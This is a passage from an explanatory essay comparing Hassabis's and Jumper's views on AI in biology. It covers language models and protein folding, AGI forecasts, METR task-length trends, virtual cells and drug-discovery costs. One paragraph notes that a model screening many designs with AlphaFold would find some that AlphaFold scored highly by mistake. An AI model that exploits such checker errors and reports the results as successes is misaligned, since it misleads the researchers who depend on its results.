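General models are much further behind in predicting protein structures. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, to write out the coordinates of 334 proteins. It scored about 0.09 on lDDT, and none of the four other general-purpose models they tested reached 0.26. The fully trained OpenFold scores about 0.90 on its own test proteins. The two sets of proteins differ, but that can't account for such a large gap.

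Liu and colleagues then tried something close to fusion. They trained Qwen on 1,000 known structures, with twelve questions about each, such as whether amino acids 23 and 147 touch. They also connected it to a decoder, a small network that turns the model's internal numbers into coordinates. With both, the lDDT score rose to 0.25. Most of that improvement seems to come from the decoder, since the original Qwen scored 0.24 with a similar decoder.

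After training on protein structures, and with the decoder removed, Qwen's average score on ten general reasoning tests unrelated to protein folding rose from 45.1% to 48.3%. Training on random shapes gave less than a third of that gain. So a language model can learn something from protein structures that helps with other tasks, which is encouraging for the fusion of specialised systems and language models.

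The effect is small, though, and Google's Gemma model gained almost nothing from the protein questions. Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. On one set of 80 puzzles about assembling cubes, the original Qwen chose answer D 79 times, and D was never correct. Its score rose from 1% to 50% after training, perhaps largely because it stopped choosing D almost every time.

These results come from a small model with little training on proteins. A leading model would probably do better, and it could simply run AlphaFold. The results show that general models don't learn protein folding from text the way they learned much of mathematics.

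### Why the laboratory is harder

Lean can reject a thousand wrong proofs using only some computer time. The agents can use each rejection to work out what to fix, and developers can use the same checks to train the next model. Jumper says a biologist with a thousand enzyme designs can only find out whether they work by making and testing them. Some tests take days and others take years, so a model gets far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes in biology.

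A correct answer is also less useful on its own in drug discovery than in mathematics, where a theorem is settled once Lean accepts the proof. Even if AlphaFold correctly predicts how a drug binds to a protein, the drug may still be toxic, or the protein may turn out not to cause the disease. Jumper points out that about 90% of drugs fail in clinical trials, after passing all earlier stages.

In some areas, the necessary data hardly exists. Only a few proteins, for example, can switch between two quite different folds. Bryant and Noé retrained AlphaFold 2 without the alternative shapes of its training proteins, then tested whether it could predict them. According to the review of fold-switching proteins, it predicted 57% correctly, mostly where the two shapes were fairly similar, and consistently failed on the fold-switchers. A language model trained on every biology paper would face the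 same shortage of examples.

Specialised systems could make up for part of this by acting as the checker. Protein designers already use AlphaFold to screen large numbers of designs on a computer, and take only the best to the laboratory. A language model could screen its own ideas in the same way, which would give it a rough version of the proof checking that Lean provides for the mathematics agents. But Lean accepts only valid proofs, whereas AlphaFold is sometimes wrong. A model that tried enough designs would eventually find some that AlphaFold rated highly by mistake, and only an experiment would reveal the error.

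## Where Hassabis claims more than Jumper

Demis Hassabis appeared on the Google DeepMind podcast on 16 December 2025, less than three weeks after Jumper. Hannah Fry interviewed both men. Jumper had called the distance to AGI "almost beside the point". Hassabis spent much of his episode on what AGI still needs and how it might change society.

He also agreed with Jumper that AI can be useful long before AGI. He originally planned for DeepMind to work towards AGI slowly in the laboratory and build specialised systems like AlphaFold along the way. Then chatbots turned out to work, and companies began to race. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), he said his preferred route might have delayed AGI by ten years, but people would have had more systems like AlphaFold in the meantime.

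### What Hassabis means by AGI

Hassabis gave his fullest definition of AGI in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, an interview with Kantrowitz at Davos in January 2026. He defines it as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit, including those of the most gifted people. It would have to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, invent a new kind of art, as Picasso did, and have the physical skill of an athlete. Proving someone else's conjecture wouldn't be enough, because he thinks coming up with an important one is much harder.

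Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein test", which Kanchwala (2026) describes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911, then see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test would be difficult to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so a system might fail for lack of data. It would also have a head start, because Einstein had published some of the theory's central ideas by 1911.

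In those two winter interviews, Hassabis listed what he thought AI systems still lacked:

- **Continual learning:** a model should go on learning after its developers release it.
- **Better memory:** it should keep what matters instead of storing everything.
- **Long-term planning:** it should be able to pursue a goal over years, as a student does when taking a degree.
- **Consistency:** it shouldn't win a gold medal in mathematics and then make a trivial mistake in logic.

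Hassabis thought these would probably take one or two big breakthroughs as well as scaling up existing methods. But he was sure that large general models would be a key part of AGI, and said DeepMind divided its effort about equally between scaling and innovation. Jumper also thinks language models need better memory, so the two men's technical views are fairly close.

They also agree about reliability. Fry asked Hassabis whether Gemini could give a confidence score as AlphaFold does, and he said it needed one. A language model calculates a probability for each token, but that doesn't show how likely a whole statement is to be true.

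### Why he expects so much from it

Hassabis looks for what he calls "root node" problems, whose solutions open up many other lines of work. Protein structure was one. Nuclear fusion is another, because very cheap clean energy would make it affordable to desalinate seawater almost anywhere, or to split water into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. He told Fortune in February 2026 that AI might eventually help people "travel the stars".

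Hassabis has a more specific reason for thinking AI can solve such problems. Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe, so no computer can try them all. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned which moves looked promising and searched only those. He saw protein folding as the same sort of problem, and thinks much of nature may be too. He guesses that an ordinary computer could model everything in the universe, though he accepts that physics might rule this out.

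AlphaFold is good evidence that this approach can work on a problem with plenty of data and a clear measure of success. It is weaker evidence about fusion, which also requires building a reactor. Hassabis nonetheless expects AGI to have ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution in a tenth of the time. Jumper makes no comparable claim in the interviews covered here.

### His changing dates

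Hassabis's latest forecast comes from a Wall Street Journal profile in October 2026. Kanchwala reports that Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years and is "updating nearer and nearer". The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 traces his earlier 2026 forecasts, and he gave another in The Big Interview in 2025.

| When | Forecast | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028–2030 |
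| 2025, The Big Interview | Maybe a 50% chance in five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| December 2025, Google DeepMind | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026, Kantrowitz | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026, McDowell | About 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026, Kanchwala | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

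Hassabis's forecasts shortened quickly during 2026, but they had lengthened the year before. His October 2026 dates fall inside the range he gave in January 2025, so it is hard to read the 2026 change as a steady response to evidence. He did explain that change at Stanford, saying that AI agents had become useful that year and that several technologies were coming together sooner than he had expected.

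### Is a date worth forecasting?

Hassabis forecasts AGI partly because he wants governments and economists to prepare. He told Fry that even five to ten years was "not long for institutions to be built", and was surprised by how little international discussion there was. Jumper was answering a different question, whether scientists can get useful results from AI without knowing how close AGI is. He hasn't said that governments should ignore the date, so the two don't directly disagree.

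There is good evidence for taking early dates seriously. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, using the time a skilled person would need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put the best model of March 2025 at about an hour. The length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months in 2024 and early 2025. If the doubling continued, the length t months after March 2025 would be:

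length ≈ 1 hour × 2^(t / d)

Here d is the doubling time in months. Small differences in it matter enormously by the dates Hassabis now gives:

| Doubling time | October 2028 | October 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | about 1,700 hours | about 13,800 hours |
| 7 months | about 70 hours | about 230 hours |

A person works roughly 2,000 hours a year. At the faster rate, models would complete projects that would take a person about ten months by late 2028, and nearly seven years by late 2029. At the slower rate, they would complete projects of about six weeks by late 2029.

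Even the faster rate wouldn't show that Hassabis's AGI had arrived. METR's figures come mostly from software tasks, and a 50% success rate is too low for many jobs. Nobody knows how to score an attempt at a new theory of physics in the same way, and these tests don't measure physical skill.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described even faster progress in its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), in which AI able to replace the best human AI researchers arrives in 2027 because each generation of AI speeds up research on the next. When the scenario came out, some of its authors expected this to take longer. The same feedback could shorten METR's doubling time, although experiments still need computing power and time.

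Hassabis's date is therefore not an outlier, and some serious forecasts are earlier. His definition of AGI is also unusually demanding, so systems could transform most office work and scientific research before they met it. A government that relied on his January 2026 forecast would have planned for AGI in 2031 at the earliest, but nine months later he was saying 2028 or 2029. Governments would do better to prepare for a range of dates, including some earlier than his.

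### What would count as a virtual cell?

A virtual cell is a computer model of a whole living cell, accurate enough to run experiments on. A biologist could switch off a gene in the model, see what happened, and then test only the most interesting cases in the laboratory. Hassabis has long wanted to build one and has suggested starting with yeast, a well-studied single-celled organism.

Jumper is more cautious. He says biologists don't even have a complete parts list for the cell. He expects useful systems that draw on many sources of information, not a classical simulation in which programmers write down each part and the rules it follows.

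His point about the parts list is well supported. In 2016, Clyde Hutchison and colleagues built a bacterium with 473 genes, close to the minimum it needed to live and grow well in the laboratory. They didn't know what 149 of those genes did. A human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and many of those proteins behave differently depending on what else is in the cell.

Researchers have made classical simulations of very simple cells. In 2012, Jonathan Karr and colleagues modelled Mycoplasma genitalium, a bacterium with 525 genes. They wrote 28 modules for processes such as copying DNA and took the numbers for the model from more than 900 publications. Doing the same for a human cell would take far more measurements than anyone has.

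But Hassabis doesn't seem to want a purely classical simulation either. He told Fry that researchers could learn simulations of biology "from the raw data", as DeepMind does with weather. Its weather models learn from past records how conditions change, which takes much less computing than calculating the physics. A learned model of a cell might predict what happens when a gene is switched off without representing every molecule. Such a model would be close to what Jumper expects, especially if it also drew on the biology literature.

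In 2025, these learned models were still far from modelling a whole cell. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven of them on predicting how cells respond when researchers change the activity of one or two genes. None beat the simple methods used for comparison. For two genes, the simplest method was to add together the effects of changing each gene alone. Newer models may do better, but this task was much easier than modelling a whole cell.

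DeepMind's AlphaGenome predicts whether changing one letter of DNA is likely to be harmful, including in the 98% of the human genome that doesn't code for proteins. Hassabis calls it the best system of its kind, but he told Cleo Abram in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO* that it probably wasn't yet accurate enough to guide gene editing. He also said that diseases caused by several mutations acting together are harder still.

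Any date for a virtual cell depends on which of these definitions people use. A model that usefully predicts the effects of switching off single genes in one type of cell could arrive many years before one that can replace the cell in any experiment.

Hassabis and Jumper differ over whether such a model would provide understanding. Hassabis told Fry that "if you can simulate it, then in some sense, you've understood it". Under Jumper's definition, a perfect simulation would let people predict and perhaps control the cell, but they would understand it only once they had extracted a few facts that fit on an index card.

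Hassabis and Jumper differ in the same way on the origin of life. Hassabis would like to run simulations of evolution millions of times with slightly different starting conditions. Jumper expects the question to stay very hard because so little direct evidence survives. The simulations could show which paths were possible, but researchers would still need evidence from the past to tell which one life took.

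### The price of a drug

Hassabis has made his boldest claims about disease. On the CBS programme 60 Minutes in April 2025, he said the end of disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". In December he told Fry that treating biology as an information processing system was how "we'll end up curing all diseases", but he gave no date. He was more guarded in October 2026, when he said he saw "hard things, but not impossible things" on the way to curing cancer.

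Jumper answers this kind of optimism by pointing out that a protein structure costs about $100,000 and a drug costs about $1 billion, so one structure accounts for a ten-thousandth of the total. The 90% failure rate in clinical trials accounts for much more of the cost.

A simple formula shows why the failures matter so much:

cost of one successful drug = cost per candidate / chance of success

If each candidate has a 10% chance of success, a company needs ten candidates on average to get one drug. At $1 billion per success, each candidate costs about $100 million. Suppose each candidate needs one new protein structure.

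| What changes | Cost of one successful drug |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 billion |
| Protein structures become free | $999 million |
| The chance of success doubles to 20% | $500 million |

This is a simplification, because a drug that fails early costs much less than one that fails in a large final trial. It also leaves out AlphaFold's main benefit, which is helping researchers find out how a disease works and choose a better target. That would raise the chance of success, and even a small increase is worth far more than free structures.

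Hassabis accepts much of this. He told Abram that knowing a protein's structure is "only one small part" of drug discovery and that about 10% of drugs get through trials. Abram, who had spoken to Jumper while preparing the interview, said Jumper had stressed the same point.

Hassabis's answer is Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he runs alongside his work at Google. It is trying to build AI systems for the other steps. One would design a compound that sticks to the protein involved in a disease. Others would check it against the roughly 20,000 other proteins in the human body, since a drug that sticks to the wrong ones can cause side effects. The company would change the compound and repeat the process many times on a computer, then test only the best versions in a laboratory.

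At Stanford, he said this could cut drug discovery from years to months, and its cost from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less. But discovery usually means the work before clinical trials, while the figure in billions normally includes trials and failed drugs. To bring the whole cost per successful drug down to $50 million at today's 10% success rate, Isomorphic could spend only $5 million on each candidate, including trials. Even if half its candidates succeeded, it could spend only $25 million on each.

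Hassabis says a drug takes about ten years to develop on average. If five of those years come before trials and AI cuts them to three months, development still takes more than five years.

### Bad molecules or the wrong target?

Isomorphic's approach should help most with drugs that fail because the molecule is poor. Jumper thinks the bigger problem is "our grand ignorance of biology". For example, scientists still argue about whether the protein amyloid beta causes Alzheimer's disease or is partly a symptom, so even a perfect molecule for blocking it might not help patients.

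Sometimes researchers know which protein matters but can't simply block it. Jumper describes one that helps carry cholesterol around the body. Researchers had only a blurry laboratory image of it until they matched the image with AlphaFold's predicted structure. The body needs this protein to move fats, so a drug would have to change how it behaves without stopping it from working.

Early trial results fit Jumper's explanation fairly well. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted drugs from companies that rely heavily on AI. Twenty-one of 24 passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety, and that rate is well above the usual one. Four of ten passed Phase II, which tests whether a drug works in patients, and that rate is about normal. AI seemed to be producing better molecules but not yet choosing better targets. Ten drugs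 is a very small sample, though, and these results predate the best current systems.

At least one promising case supports the other side. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for a fatal lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to design a drug called rentosertib. In 2025 the company reported a trial of 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those taking a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. A larger trial would have to confirm this result, but it suggests that AI can sometimes help with the biology too.

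Isomorphic has yet to provide this kind of evidence. Hassabis had hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of 2025. 澎湃新闻 reported in October 2026 that the company planned to apply for its first human trial and begin it by the end of the year. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May, and Hassabis told Abram it had 18 or 19 drug programmes. The company says its newest system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of proteins binding to drug-like molecules. This is impressive progress on making molecules, but it provides little evidence about whether they will cure anyone.

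If the first trial starts on time and the remaining stages take six years, Isomorphic would have its first approved drug around the end of 2032. Curing all diseases by 2035 would then require an enormous number of other drugs to pass through trials at the same time. AGI could improve the odds by finding the causes of poorly understood diseases, and much better predictions might persuade regulators to accept smaller trials. But some treatments, such as those meant to prevent dementia, need years of observation to show whether they work.

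### When one step gets faster

Jumper's guess that AlphaFold made structural biology "maybe" 10% faster shows how a huge improvement in one step can have a modest effect on a whole field. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for this:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Cutting a year in the laboratory to five minutes on a computer makes that work about 100,000 times faster. For the whole field to become 10% faster, AlphaFold would only need to replace about 9% of the work. Making AlphaFold even faster would change almost nothing, because researchers would still have to do the other 91%.

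A general system could speed up much more of the work than AlphaFold does, which is the best reason to expect AGI to have a larger effect. But if AI helps scientists produce hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, the speed of testing will limit how fast the whole field advances.

Automated laboratories could clear some of that backlog. They would help less with clinical trials, where the slowest part is often waiting to see what happens to patients.

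### How much their jobs explain

Hassabis was still DeepMind's chief executive when he gave most of these interviews, and he had to explain to investors, governments and the public why AGI deserved so much money and attention. He has led Isomorphic throughout, so he also has a financial reason to be optimistic about drug discovery. Jumper led a research team and mostly answered questions about a finished system whose errors he knew well. Fry asked Hassabis where AI was heading and asked Jumper mainly about proteins, which would have made their answers differ even if they agreed about everything.

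But Hassabis's job can't explain all of his ambition. DeepMind's business plan in 2010 was to "solve intelligence" and then "use it to solve everything else", which he says investors found confusing at the time. He gave his shortest recent forecast in October 2026, two months after handing over the daily running of the company. In the August memo, published in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he told staff that he had worked towards AGI all his life and felt it was "close at hand".

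Hassabis has also said things that don't help sell AI. He told Fry that parts of the industry were probably in a bubble. At Stanford he said the public was right to be worried, and complained that people in AI should stop talking about curing cancer "in the hypothetical" and "actually cure cancer", a standard Jumper would probably accept.
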